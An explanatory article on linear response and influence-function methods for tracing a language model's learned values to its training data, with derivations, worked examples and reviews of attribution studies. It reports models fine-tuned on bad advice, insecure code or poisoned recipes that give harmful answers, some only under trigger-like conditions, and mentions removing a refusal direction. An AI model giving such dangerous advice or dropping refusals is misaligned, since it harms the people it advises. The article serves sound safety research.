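# Linear response methods for tracing a model's learned values to its training data

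## What it means to ask which data shaped a value

Training data attribution methods trace a machine-learning model's behaviour to the data it was trained on. Linear response methods are a branch of these that use differentiation to estimate, without retraining the model, how some measurable feature of it would change if part of its training data had counted for slightly more or less. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s to find data points that distort an estimate, and physicists had a closely related one earlier. Researchers now apply it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, partly to find out where a model's values come from. A "value" here is a lasting disposition that shows in what the model does, such as a readiness to recommend dangerous things to people who ask for help.

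In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) studied a typical case by further training OLMo 3 7B, an open language model, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. A second language model then graded its answers to 44 test questions about everyday relationships, safety and the model's own outlook, and marked about 45% of the answers as misaligned. Such broad harm after narrow training is called emergent misalignment, and anyone responsible for such a model would want to know which of the 5,900 examples caused it.

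All the training examples were bad advice, so reading them does not show which ones led the model to give harmful answers. Researchers usually ask instead how often the model would give harmful answers if particular examples had weighed less in training, which they can check by retraining on altered data. When Paulo and colleagues deleted a random fifth of the examples and retrained, the misalignment rate hardly changed. It fell to about 40% when they deleted the fifth that their attribution scores ranked as most influential, and rose to almost 55% when they deleted the lowest-ranked fifth.

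The counterfactual question may not have a short answer. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, reports that filtering worked for emergent misalignment from a known bad source, but that many broad behaviours of a fine-tuned model still appeared after training on coding examples alone. The post suggests, as a best guess, that almost any slice of the fine-tuning data can shift the model into a general assistant-like mode. If so, removing any one part changes little, and a correct attribution would give each part only a small share of the credit.

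### Weights, losses and stages of training

A language model is a formula with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The loss on an example measures how badly the model predicted it, usually as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that followed. A token with probability 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 has a loss of 4.6. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased. Training repeatedly computes the gradient on a batch of examples and moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at some point during training.

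Developers train a model in stages, any of which may contribute to a disposition in the finished model. In pretraining, the model learns to predict an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. Fine-tuning, which the bad-advice experiment used, continues training on a smaller, chosen set, often questions paired with example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Preference training uses examples of better and worse responses, and Ai2 (2026), the institute that makes the OLMo models, warns that it can strengthen behaviour no one thought to test for.

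### Upweighting an example, shifting a distribution

The mathematics needs a number to explain. An observable is any number $\phi(w)$ that one can compute from the weights $w$, for instance the loss on a particular query or the probability of a harmful answer (choosing a number that really stands for a value is a problem of its own). Training pushes down the average loss over $n$ examples. Upweighting an example $z$ means adding a little more of its loss to that average:

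$$L_\varepsilon(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i(w) + \varepsilon\,\ell_z(w)$$

An example is either in a dataset or out of it, so we can't differentiate with respect to its inclusion. We can instead continuously vary the weight $\varepsilon$ on an extra loss term for an example $z$. Setting $\varepsilon = 0$ gives the original training problem, and setting $\varepsilon = -1/n$ cancels $z$'s original contribution to the loss. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) uses this cancellation to connect upweighting to deletion. The influence of $z$ on $\phi$ is the derivative of $\phi$ with respect to $\varepsilon$ at $\varepsilon = 0$, with the model's parameters adjusting to the altered loss.

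Influence is positive when upweighting the example raises the observable $\phi$. Whether that is desirable depends on $\phi$. If $\phi$ is the rate of harmful answers, an example with positive influence promotes harm. If $\phi$ is the loss on a good answer, an example with positive influence makes that answer less likely, and one with negative influence makes it more likely. Some papers instead score the effect of deleting the example, which reverses the signs.

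Often the interesting question concerns a kind of data and no single example. What if the training mix had held a bit more medical text, or a bit less fiction? For this, Elliott and Murfet (2026), in *Susceptibilities and Patterning*, write $q$ for the training distribution and $q'$ for a probe distribution, the kind of data toward which one shifts, and mix the two:

$$q_h = (1-h)\,q + h\,q'$$

With $h = 0.05$, one example in twenty comes from the probe distribution and the rest from the old mix. Since the proportions must sum to one, adding medical text reduces the share of everything else, and the average loss changes at the rate $L^{q'} - L$, the loss on the probe data minus the loss on the ordinary training data. The response to a shift therefore measures the effect of the probe data relative to typical training data. If $q'$ puts all its weight on one example, the response is that example's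 influence minus the average influence over the training distribution. Elliott and Murfet also show that the response to any probe distribution is the average of these one-example responses, weighted by how often each example occurs in it, so a single set of scores is enough to calculate the response to any shift.

Linear response is the step from this derivative to a prediction. One multiplies the derivative at the unchanged system by the size of the change:

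$$\phi(h) \approx \phi(0) + h\,\phi'(0)$$

Suppose a model gives harmful answers 45% of the time, and the derivative toward a distribution of sound advice is −60 percentage points per unit of $h$. A shift of $h = 0.05$ should then lower the rate by 3 points, to 42%. At $h = 1$, the same linear approximation gives −15%, which is impossible. If the response is smooth, the error shrinks like $h^2$ for small changes, but the derivative alone doesn't determine how small $h$ must be for the approximation to be accurate. For a large change, such as deleting a fifth of a dataset, the predicted effect is minus the sum of the deleted examples' influences, divided by $n$, but only retraining can show whether that prediction still holds.

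The idea comes from both statistics and physics. In statistics, Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, used "essentially the first derivative of an estimator" to study how robust a statistic is, and Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, gave a measure of how much each data point contributes to a fitted regression. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought the method to neural networks in 2017 with practical algorithms that compute the derivative from gradients and the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. In physics, a weak magnetic field changes the magnetisation of iron, and the fluctuation–dissipation theorem, which Herbert Callen and Theodore Welton proved in 1951, relates the size of such a response to the fluctuations of the undisturbed system. Elliott and Murfet adapt this by replacing configurations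 of the material with weights, energy with loss, and the external field with a shift in the data. The derivative then equals, up to sign and scale, a covariance over many nearby settings of the weights.

### Checking a prediction by retraining

Leave-one-out retraining directly tests whether an example $z$ shaped a value, by training one model on all the data and another on everything except $z$, then comparing the observable in the two models. Covering a whole dataset this way takes one training run per example, which is infeasible for a language model.

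A test that takes less compute is to delete a whole group of high-ranking or low-ranking examples together and retrain on the rest, as Paulo and colleagues did. It needs a comparison with random deletion of the same size, because losing any data can affect the model. With a fixed number of passes through the data, a smaller dataset also means fewer training steps. *LoRIF* (2026), a paper on storing gradients compactly, notes this confounder in its own deletion experiments, which used GPT2-small, a language model with 124 million weights, and 232,585 blocks of text. Deleting just the 128 highest-ranked blocks for a query raised the model's perplexity on it (a measure of how badly it predicts the text) by about 0.9 on average over ten queries. Lost training steps can hardly account for that, since 128 blocks are only about 0.05% of the data. Deleting 25% of the data raised perplexity by 13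 points, but that rise combines the effect of losing those particular blocks with the effect of training for fewer steps. Paulo and colleagues repeated some of the remaining examples to keep the number of steps constant, and saw almost no difference in their results.

Group deletion tests only the ends of a ranking. For a broader check, researchers rely on the linear datamodeling score, which Sung Min Park and colleagues introduced in 2023. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a practical substitute for thousands of leave-one-out runs. To compute the score, researchers draw many random subsets of the training data, retrain the model on each, and record the observable. They then use the attribution method to predict the observable for each subset by adding up the influences of the examples in it. The score is the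 Spearman rank correlation between the predicted and recorded values. It is 1 if they put the subsets in the same order, −1 if they put them in the opposite order, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

An invented dataset has six examples, whose influences on the rate of harmful answers, in arbitrary units, are A +5, B +3, C +1, D 0, E −2 and F −4. Five subsets of three examples each might give the following results.

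| Subset | Sum of influences | Predicted rank | Harmful answers after retraining | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, D | +8 | 1 | 41% | 1 |
| A, C, F | +2 | 2 | 30% | 3 |
| B, D, E | +1 | 3 | 34% | 2 |
| A, E, F | −1 | 4 | 25% | 4 |
| C, E, F | −5 | 5 | 22% | 5 |

Only the second and third places are swapped, and the score is 0.9. If the method makes one large error and gives C an influence of +20, the two subsets containing C move to the top of the predicted order. The score then falls to −0.1, even though the other five influences are as accurate as before. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) warns of this sensitivity to a single outlier. Real scores are often far below 0.9. On GPT2-small, the compressed methods that *LoRIF* compares under tight storage limits score between 0.05 and 0.21.

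The second column assumes that the influences of separate examples add up. When two examples teach the same thing, each may seem unnecessary while the other is present, so the sum of their separate influences can understate the effect of removing both. The score is also based on random subsets, whereas someone repairing a model deletes a group chosen by the ranking. A good score is therefore some reason to expect a targeted deletion to work, but the deletion still needs its own test.

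### Why one retraining run is weak evidence

Two training runs on identical data produce different models if their random seeds differ, because the seed fixes the order in which examples arrive and the starting values of any new weights. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned small language models on harmless instruction data five times, changing only the seed. In the most extreme case, the share of unsafe requests that the model fulfilled ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. Low rates can vary just as much in relative terms. Three runs on the same insecure code in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gave misalignment rates of 4.25%, 1.75% and 2.75%, with wide, overlapping intervals. If the second run had used filtered data, the filter would have seemed to cut misalignment by more than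 half.

Fixing only the starting weights or only the data order still leaves much of the random variation between training runs. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the final loss of a model with 300 million weights had a standard deviation of 0.0082 across runs when both varied, 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the data order varied. Each estimate comes from five runs, so the small differences between them mean little.

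Averaging over several runs helps more. Suppose the misalignment rate has a standard deviation of 3 points from run to run. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of about 4.2 points, so a 5-point drop like the one in the bad-advice experiment could easily be chance. Averaging twelve runs on each side reduces that standard deviation to about 1.2 points, and the same drop is then unlikely to be chance. Paulo and colleagues trained twelve models per condition, from four initialisations and three data orders.

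Noise is a bigger problem for single examples, because their effect is so much smaller. In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) took each training image and sampled 50 models trained with it and 50 trained without it, each set drawn from ten runs. They then tested whether the effect of leaving the image out differed from zero. For a small network trained on 500 photographs, the average p-value (the chance of an effect at least this large if the true effect were zero) was 0.69 when initialisation varied and still 0.49 when only the composition of the batches varied. On an easier task with three kinds of handwritten digit and a fixed initialisation, it was 0.025. So some influences are real and stable, but many pairs of training and test images had no dependable effect for a method to predict.

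Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, conclude that attribution methods should predict changes in the whole distribution of models that a dataset can produce, from which each training run is one draw. In a toy regression, they found a data point whose removal moved the average prediction only modestly but made the predictions of different runs spread far apart. Most tests measure only the average effect, and even that takes many training runs. *LoRIF* reports using 2,550 runs of GPT2-small to measure it for just 50 training examples. The runs covered 50 seeds, each with one model trained on the full data and 50 trained with one example missing, all with the same starting weights and batches. Even with most of the chance averaged out, the scores recovered the order of single-example effects only loosely, with a rank correlation between predicted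 and measured effects of 0.36 for an existing method and 0.40 for the paper's own.

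## Turning a value into a number that can be differentiated

Most attribution methods use the gradient of an observable, so a disposition such as a readiness to give dangerous advice must first be expressed as a number that varies smoothly with the weights. Researchers usually measure the misalignment rate by sampling answers and counting the bad ones. This count does not vary smoothly, because a tiny change to the weights normally leaves every sampled answer unchanged. The probabilities of those answers do vary smoothly, and researchers build observables from them or from the model's internal activity.

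### The probability of a chosen answer

The simplest observable is the log-probability of one written answer. Paulo and colleagues' test questions include whether a person can go scuba diving without any training. A researcher could write a reckless reply to this question and compute the log-probability the model assigns to it. This log-probability is the negative of the model's loss on the reply, so ordinary training software already computes its gradient.

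A training example can make the reckless reply more likely without teaching recklessness. Perhaps it only teaches the model to write short, cheerful English, or to talk about diving. Subtracting the log-probability of a sensible reply in the same style removes much of this:

$$\phi(w) = \log p_w(y_{\text{bad}} \mid x) - \log p_w(y_{\text{good}} \mid x)$$

Suppose that upweighting one example raises the log-probabilities of both the good and the bad reply at a rate of 0.5, while upweighting another raises the bad reply's log-probability at a rate of 0.3 and lowers the good reply's at a rate of 0.1. The first example has more influence on the bad reply. But its influence on the margin, which is the bad reply's log-probability minus the good reply's, is zero, while the second example's is 0.4.

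Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested how much the subtraction matters for English grammar in small language models. They removed sentences showing a given construction from the training data, retrained, and kept the queries that only the model with the full data got right. They then counted how many of the ten top-ranked training sentences for each query contained the construction. For sentences like "there are few cars", ranking by the correct sentence alone worked about as well as ranking by the margin. For reflexive pronouns ("the boy hurt himself" against "herself"), the margin was essential. Even then, at most 30% of the top ten contained a reflexive for the model trained on the most text, though the share was higher for models trained on less. A plain word-matching search found reflexives every time. Many of the other retrieved sentences were indirectly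 relevant, as "the boy hurt his knee" is to "the boy hurt himself".

Both observables score prewritten answers, which the model might never give. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *NICE Data Selection for Instruction Tuning in LLMs with Non-differentiable Evaluation Metric*, point out that data selection methods often use next-token loss as a proxy because the metric people care about has no gradient. In the workshop version, *NICE*, their example is that a lower loss on sample programs does not guarantee that more of the model's own programs pass their tests.

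### A judge's score, averaged over sampled answers

The alternative is to let the model answer freely and have a judge score the results. Write $s(y)$ for the judge's score of an answer $y$. The observable is the expected score:

$$J(w) = \sum_y p_w(y \mid x)\, s(y)$$

The judge is a separate, fixed model, so only the probabilities depend on the weights. Since $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$, the gradient is

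$$\nabla J = \sum_y p_w(y \mid x)\, s(y)\, \nabla \log p_w(y \mid x)$$

The probabilities always sum to one, so $\sum_y p\,\nabla \log p = \nabla 1 = 0$. Subtracting a constant from every score therefore changes nothing, and the useful constant is the mean score $\bar{s}$:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[(s(y) - \bar{s})\, \nabla \log p_w(y \mid x)\big]$$

One can estimate the gradient of the expected score by sampling answers, scoring them, and averaging the gradients of their log-probabilities, weighted by the centred scores. The judge that scores the answers doesn't have to be differentiable, so it can be a person or a set of software tests.

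Take a model with only two possible answers, a harmful one with probability 0.3 and score 1, and a safe one with probability 0.7 and score 0. The mean score is 0.3, and the gradient comes to

$$0.3 \times 0.7\,\nabla\log p_{\text{harm}} + 0.7 \times (-0.3)\,\nabla\log p_{\text{safe}} = 0.21\,(\nabla\log p_{\text{harm}} - \nabla\log p_{\text{safe}})$$

This is the gradient of the margin, multiplied by $p(1-p)$. If the harmful answer has a probability of only 0.01, the multiplier is about 0.01. A sample of ten answers also has about a 90% chance of containing no harmful ones. When that happens, all the centred scores are zero, so the estimate is zero and the method can't trace the behaviour.

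Centring matters because samples are small. Suppose three sampled answers have harm scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2. The mean is 0.5, so the centred weights are +0.4, −0.1 and −0.3. A training example that only teaches the model to give advice in English might raise all three log-probabilities at a rate of 0.2. With centred weights, its influence is 0.2 × (0.4 − 0.1 − 0.3) / 3 = 0. With the raw scores, it would be 0.2 × 1.5 / 3 = 0.1, and the example would seem to promote harm. The shared part would cancel without centring in an average over every possible answer, but it does not cancel in a small sample.

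Paulo and colleagues sampled ten answers to each of their 44 questions and subtracted each question's mean score from the scores of its answers. A single mean for all questions would have worked less well, because their models gave more misaligned answers to questions about safety than to questions about the model's outlook. Most answers to a safety question would have scored above the common mean on harm, so the gradient would have partly tracked the topic. Including each answer in the mean subtracted from it shrinks the estimate by a tenth on average but doesn't change the ranking of training examples.

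The result still depends on the judge. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored identical answers with different judge models and different rules for borderline scores, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. This variation matters less for attribution, because a judge that is harsher by a constant amount changes the misalignment rate but leaves centred scores the same. The ranking of training examples can still change if judges disagree about which answers are worse, or by how much. Paulo and colleagues dropped a leading phrase from the judge's instructions after criticism of such phrases, and their scores barely changed.

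### A direction in the model's activations

Each layer of a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called its activations. A direction $v$ in that space can measure a trait. One way to find such a direction is to average the activations over answers that show the trait and subtract the average over answers that show its opposite. Another is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the trait from the activations. A third is to use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few directions in a large dictionary. Many of the dictionary's directions match a recognisable topic. The observable is the activation along the chosen direction, $f_v(x; w) = v \cdot a(x; w)$.

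Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, put this observable in place of the loss on a query. Up to sign, their score for a training example $z$ is

$$\nabla_w f_v(x)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_w \ell_z$$

where the inverse of the Hessian, $H^{-1}$, accounts for how steeply the training loss curves in each direction. They also derived cheaper scores by simplifying it. Replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix, and then ignoring how a change of weights made for one text carries over to another, leaves the product of $v$ with the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations. For that gradient they substituted the difference between the activations on the training answer and on the model's own answer to the same prompt. The cheapest score leaves out the model's own answer as well. These are drastic steps, and the substitution rests on a plausible resemblance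 more than on a proof, so the case for the cheap scores has to come from retraining.

| Method | What it scores | Seconds for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Effect on the loss of a sampled bad answer | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | Effect on the activation along $v$ | 1,170 |
| Projection Difference | Activation along $v$ on the training answer, minus that on the model's own answer | 142 |
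| Vector Filter | Activation along $v$ on the training answer | 57 |

The times leave out the work of preparing the inverse Hessian, which only the two slow methods need.

Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, on four datasets: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code, and school mathematics with wrong solutions. Half the examples in each dataset were sound. A language model scored the fine-tuned models' answers from 0 to 100 for how "evil" or sycophantic they were. The researchers used each model's highest-scoring answers as queries for the two gradient methods. They then removed the top-ranked or bottom-ranked training examples and retrained.

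Concept Influence was the best method for separating harmful from harmless data on all four datasets for Qwen's "evil" score, but the ranking varied in other cases. Projection Difference did best for sycophancy on the opinions and medical data. Vector Filter did well on Llama but sometimes failed completely on the mathematics data, whose topic is far from the trait. Training on the full insecure code dataset gave Qwen an "evil" score of about 1, while training on a small subset with the highest influence gave a score about ten times higher. Half of each dataset was harmless, so much of the task was telling harmful examples from harmless ones, which is easier than ranking examples that are all harmful.

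On ordinary data, the score that needed the least compute, Vector Filter, worked best. Kowal and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2-7B on OpenAssistant, a set of volunteer-written conversations. Training on all the English data raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that Vector Filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score, with an "evil" score of 0.8. This is useful for choosing data, but it doesn't show that the filter identified what caused the harm in the full run, because the model also trained on far less data.

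Activation directions carry information about how values generalise. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained four base models toward 49 values, one at a time, and measured how each resulting model chose in scenarios where two values support different actions. They then tested whether similar values shift together. Similarity between activation directions, computed before this training, had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the measured shifts, compared with 0.05 for similarity between written descriptions of the values.

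However, a direction may track something that merely accompanies the trait. When Gupta and colleagues gave two published deception probes honest material that resembled deception, such as sarcasm or an actor reciting a liar's line, the probes often flagged it as deception. Tracing such a direction to the training data would find the data that taught the model about deceptive situations, whether or not that data made the model deceive anyone.

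### Many prompts for one disposition

No single prompt captures a disposition, but combining prompts is easy, because the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives:

$$\phi = \sum_k c_k \phi_k \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{d\phi}{d\varepsilon} = \sum_k c_k \frac{d\phi_k}{d\varepsilon}$$

If upweighting a training example has influences of +4, +1 and −2 on the scores for three prompts, its influence on the sum of those scores is +3. This addition is exact, whereas adding up the effects of removing several training examples is an approximation. It also reduced computation for Paulo and colleagues, who could combine 440 scored answers into one gradient and compare it with each training example once.

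The sum doesn't show how an example's influence is spread across prompts. An example with +3 on one prompt and zero on the others gets the same total as one with +1 on each of three, though only the second looks like it has a general effect. Prompts with large gradients also dominate the sum unless one chooses the weights $c_k$ to even them out. One of the selection rules in *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities* (2025) scores each example by its largest influence on any query. This suits a search for data that helps with at least one task, but for a disposition it would favour examples that matter to a single prompt.

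In the bad-advice experiment, Paulo and colleagues built the gradient from half of their questions, tested the retrained models on all of them, and got the same behaviour as when they built it from the full set. Gradients from one type of question also worked reasonably well for the other types. These results are decent evidence that the scores captured something broader than the wording of particular questions, at least among ordinary chat questions.

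### From behaviour to value

Some dispositions appear only under particular conditions. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which, all for fish dishes, contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked how to make a quick buck, but it gave them 4.3% of the time when the question specified the maritime industry, and 8.7% of the time when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip. They also trained on insecure code mixed with harmless conversations. Even when insecure code made up as much as 90% of the mix, the resulting models gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. The rate was 25% when the instructions asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembles the training data.

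If an attribution study used only the standard questions here, nearly all the sampled answers would be safe. The score-weighted gradient would then reflect small differences between safe answers, and the resulting ranking would be misleading but look normal. Prompts that imitate the training data guard against this, if the researcher knows which features to imitate.

Knowing all of a model's answers to a set of queries may not reveal the goal behind them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an agent that learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. In the original levels, getting the coin and going to that spot require the same moves, so an observable computed there has the same value for a perfect coin-seeker and a perfect spot-seeker. Tracing the agent's success to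 particular training episodes would therefore not show which goal they had taught.

Beliefs make the problem worse, because the same behaviour is consistent with many pairings of a model of the world with a goal (*Math for AI safety*, 2026). A chatbot that recommends a dangerous remedy may be trying to harm the user, or it may be trying to help but have learned false medical claims. The judge's score is the same in both cases, although the developer would need to fix them differently.

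To separate two goals, one can test a model in situations where they call for different actions. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses "distinguishing" levels of this kind, where some of its trained agents did badly on the true goal while scoring well on a proxy. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents agents trained to seek certain objects with two objects at once and measures how often they choose each. The scenarios of Liu and colleagues do the same for language models. One could ask the chatbot factual questions about the remedy in an exam setting. If it answers that the remedy is dangerous, false belief is a poor explanation of its advice. The margin between the two actions in such a situation is an observable, so attribution can start from it, though these tests separate only the goals that somebody thought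 to compare.

More mundane explanations for misaligned answers also need to be ruled out. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3.1-8B on harmless statements of unpopular aesthetic taste, and 5.88% of the model's coherent answers counted as misaligned. So a low misalignment rate after training on bad data may have little to do with the data being bad. They recommend comparing the results with those from harmless but unusual data, and checking that the model has not just become less capable.

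Testing a claim about what inside the model produces a behaviour requires an intervention. Gupta and colleagues cite work on refusal in which researchers removed a direction from several open models. The models then stopped refusing harmful requests, while their scores on general benchmarks stayed close to normal. A direction that passes such a test is a much better query for attribution than one that only predicts labels well.

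## Influence functions

The influence of a training example depends on the gradient of the observable and on how the weights would move if that example counted for slightly more. Influence functions estimate that movement from the curvature of the loss around the trained weights, so they require only one trained model.

### Deriving the formula

Let $w(\varepsilon)$ be the weights that minimise the training loss after upweighting example $i$ by $\varepsilon$, so that $w(0)$ is the model as trained. The gradient of a smooth function is zero at its minimum, which gives

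$$\nabla L(w(\varepsilon)) + \varepsilon\,\nabla \ell_i(w(\varepsilon)) = 0$$

This already assumes that training has reached a minimum, since otherwise the gradient would not be zero at $\varepsilon = 0$. It also assumes that the minimum is locally unique, because if nearby weights had equally low loss, there would be no single $w(\varepsilon)$.

The left-hand side stays at zero as $\varepsilon$ varies, so its derivative is zero too. At $\varepsilon = 0$ this means

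$$H\,\frac{dw}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla\ell_i = 0$$

where $H$ is the Hessian of the training loss. Upweighting the example adds a push to the total gradient, and the weights move until the rest of the gradient cancels it. A third assumption, that $H$ is invertible, lets one solve for the movement of the weights, and the chain rule then gives the influence on $\phi$:

$$\frac{dw}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad \frac{d\phi}{d\varepsilon} = -\nabla\phi^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_i$$

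The last assumption is that the change is infinitesimal, which the deletion of a whole example is not.

Suppose $\phi$ is the loss on a query that closely resembles example $i$, so the two gradients point the same way. The influence is then negative, which means the example is helpful. The inverse Hessian adjusts the size of the effect. In directions where the loss curves steeply, a small move of the weights cancels the example's push, so the example has little effect. In shallow directions, the same push moves the weights much further.

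### Ten data points

Take a model with a single weight $w$ and the loss $\tfrac12(w-x)^2$ on a data point $x$. Nine points lie at 0 and one at 1. The average loss is lowest at the mean, $w = 0.1$, and its second derivative is 1 everywhere. At $w = 0.1$ the gradient for the last point is $0.1 - 1 = -0.9$. If the observable is $w$ itself, the influence of that point is $-1 \times 1 \times (-0.9) = 0.9$ per unit of $\varepsilon$. One copy of a point carries a weight of 1/10, so the influence per copy is 0.09. (Bayesian influence functions give the same 0.09 as a covariance.)

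| Change to the data | Predicted $w$ | Actual $w$ |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the point at 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Add ten more copies of it | 1.0 | 0.55 |
| Remove five of the points at 0 | 0.15 | 0.2 |

This problem has a unique minimum and an invertible Hessian, so all the error comes from the size of the change. The exact solution is $w(\varepsilon) = (0.1 + \varepsilon)/(1 + \varepsilon)$. The denominator is the curvature of the altered loss, which the influence formula holds fixed at 1. Adding ten copies doubles the curvature, and as it grows, each new copy moves the weight less than the one before.

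Since at least 1981, statisticians have studied correcting this by using the curvature of the remaining data. Without the point at 1, the curvature is 0.9, so the predicted move is $-0.09/0.9 = -0.1$, which is exactly right. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) proposes adding up these corrected steps to predict the effect of removing a group. For the five points at 0, this gives 0.156, only slightly better than 0.15, because each step accounts for removing only one of the five points.

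### Running it on a large network

Neural networks violate the assumption that training ends at a minimum of the loss where the Hessian is invertible. Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and many settings of the weights give the same outputs. In a model with two weights whose output is $u + v$, raising $u$ and lowering $v$ by the same amount leaves the output unchanged. The loss has zero curvature in that direction, so the Hessian has no inverse. Away from a minimum, the curvature can also be negative in some directions.

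The usual fix first replaces the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix $G$, which keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of the network's outputs and drops the curvature of the outputs as functions of the weights. The common losses are convex in the outputs, so $G$ has no negative curvatures. Researchers then add a small positive number $\lambda$ to every curvature, which is called damping, so that $G + \lambda I$ always has an inverse. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the multiplier for a direction of curvature 1 falls from 1 to about 0.99, while the multiplier for a direction of curvature 0.0001 falls from 10,000 to about 99. In the two-weight model, damping splits any move equally between $u$ and $v$, which is the shortest way to change their sum.

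The other obstacle is size. For the 124 million weights of GPT2-small, the Hessian would have about $1.5 \times 10^{16}$ entries and take up about 60 petabytes at four bytes each. But each observable requires only one vector, $v = (G + \lambda I)^{-1}\nabla\phi$, rather than the whole inverse. The influence of each training example is then minus the dot product of its gradient with $v$. Software can also multiply $G$ by a vector without storing $G$, using a small multiple of the compute needed for a gradient.

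Conjugate gradients, a standard method for large systems of equations, uses these products to find $v$ step by step, choosing each new direction so that it does not undo earlier progress. It can be stopped early at some loss of accuracy, but it works poorly when each product is computed from a random batch of the data. LiSSA, which Koh and Liang also used, works with random batches. It sums a matrix version of a series like $1/0.5 = 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + \dots$. Zhu and Cangelosi note that it often needs thousands of steps. Stopping after $J$ steps of size $\alpha$ has roughly the effect of adding $1/(\alpha J)$ to the damping, which mostly shrinks the components of $v$ in low-curvature directions.

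EK-FAC, short for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, swaps $G$ for a matrix that is easy to invert. In one layer of a network, the gradient for the weights is a product of the layer's inputs $a$ and the signal $s$ that comes back from its outputs. The layer's block of $G$ is therefore an average of Kronecker products, in which each entry of one matrix multiplies the whole of another. The method approximates this average of products by a product of averages:

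$$\mathbb{E}\big[aa^\top \otimes ss^\top\big] \approx \mathbb{E}\big[aa^\top\big] \otimes \mathbb{E}\big[ss^\top\big] = A \otimes S$$

The inverse of $A \otimes S$ is $A^{-1} \otimes S^{-1}$. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block has $10^{12}$ entries, but $A$ and $S$ have only a million entries each. To get this saving, the method treats inputs and returning signals as independent and ignores interactions between layers. The eigenvalue correction remeasures the curvature along the directions that $A$ and $S$ pick out, but doesn't change those directions. Zhu and Cangelosi argue that EK-FAC has a much smaller error than LiSSA on large models, but their bound assumes that the directions are exactly right.

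TRAK, which Park and colleagues introduced along with the linear datamodeling score, uses random projection to shrink each gradient from millions of numbers to perhaps 4,096. It multiplies every gradient by the same random matrix, which approximately preserves the dot products between gradients and makes the curvature matrix small enough to invert directly. The projection mixes many directions together, so it loses fine differences in curvature between them.

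Plain gradient similarity takes the dot product of the two gradients and ignores curvature. This can reverse the ranking of training examples. Suppose the query's gradient is (1, 1), and the curvature is 10 in the first direction and 0.01 in the second. A training example with gradient (1, 0) has a similarity of 1 but an influence of only −0.1. One with gradient (0, 0.1) has a similarity of 0.1 but an influence of −10. Correcting for curvature may matter for tracing traits because, according to *Steering by Influence* (2026), it plays down directions that disturb the model broadly and so favours examples specific to the concept.

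### ASTRA

More computation cannot improve an EK-FAC answer, and it improves a LiSSA answer slowly. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* combines the two in an algorithm called ASTRA. It starts from the EK-FAC solution, uses exact products with $G$ (or unbiased estimates from batches) to measure the remaining error, and then uses the EK-FAC matrix $P$ to choose the next step:

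$$v_{k+1} = v_k - \alpha\,(P + \lambda I)^{-1}\big[(G + \lambda I)\,v_k - \nabla\phi\big]$$

The bracket is zero only at the correct solution, so the simplifications in EK-FAC affect how fast the algorithm converges but not the solution it reaches. The algorithm usually converged in fewer than 200 steps.

The experiments covered small networks for tabular and image data, and GPT-2 fine-tuned on 4,656 passages of Wikipedia text. Scoring the methods on GPT-2 alone took 1,000 fine-tuning runs, ten for each of 100 random halves of the data. ASTRA reached linear datamodeling scores of around 0.5 in many settings. Averaging the influence scores of models trained with different seeds often raised this to 0.6. The largest gain was on ResNet-9, where EK-FAC scored 0.25 and ASTRA with averaging scored 0.6. ResNet-9 is an image network with convolution layers, which require further simplifications in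 EK-FAC.

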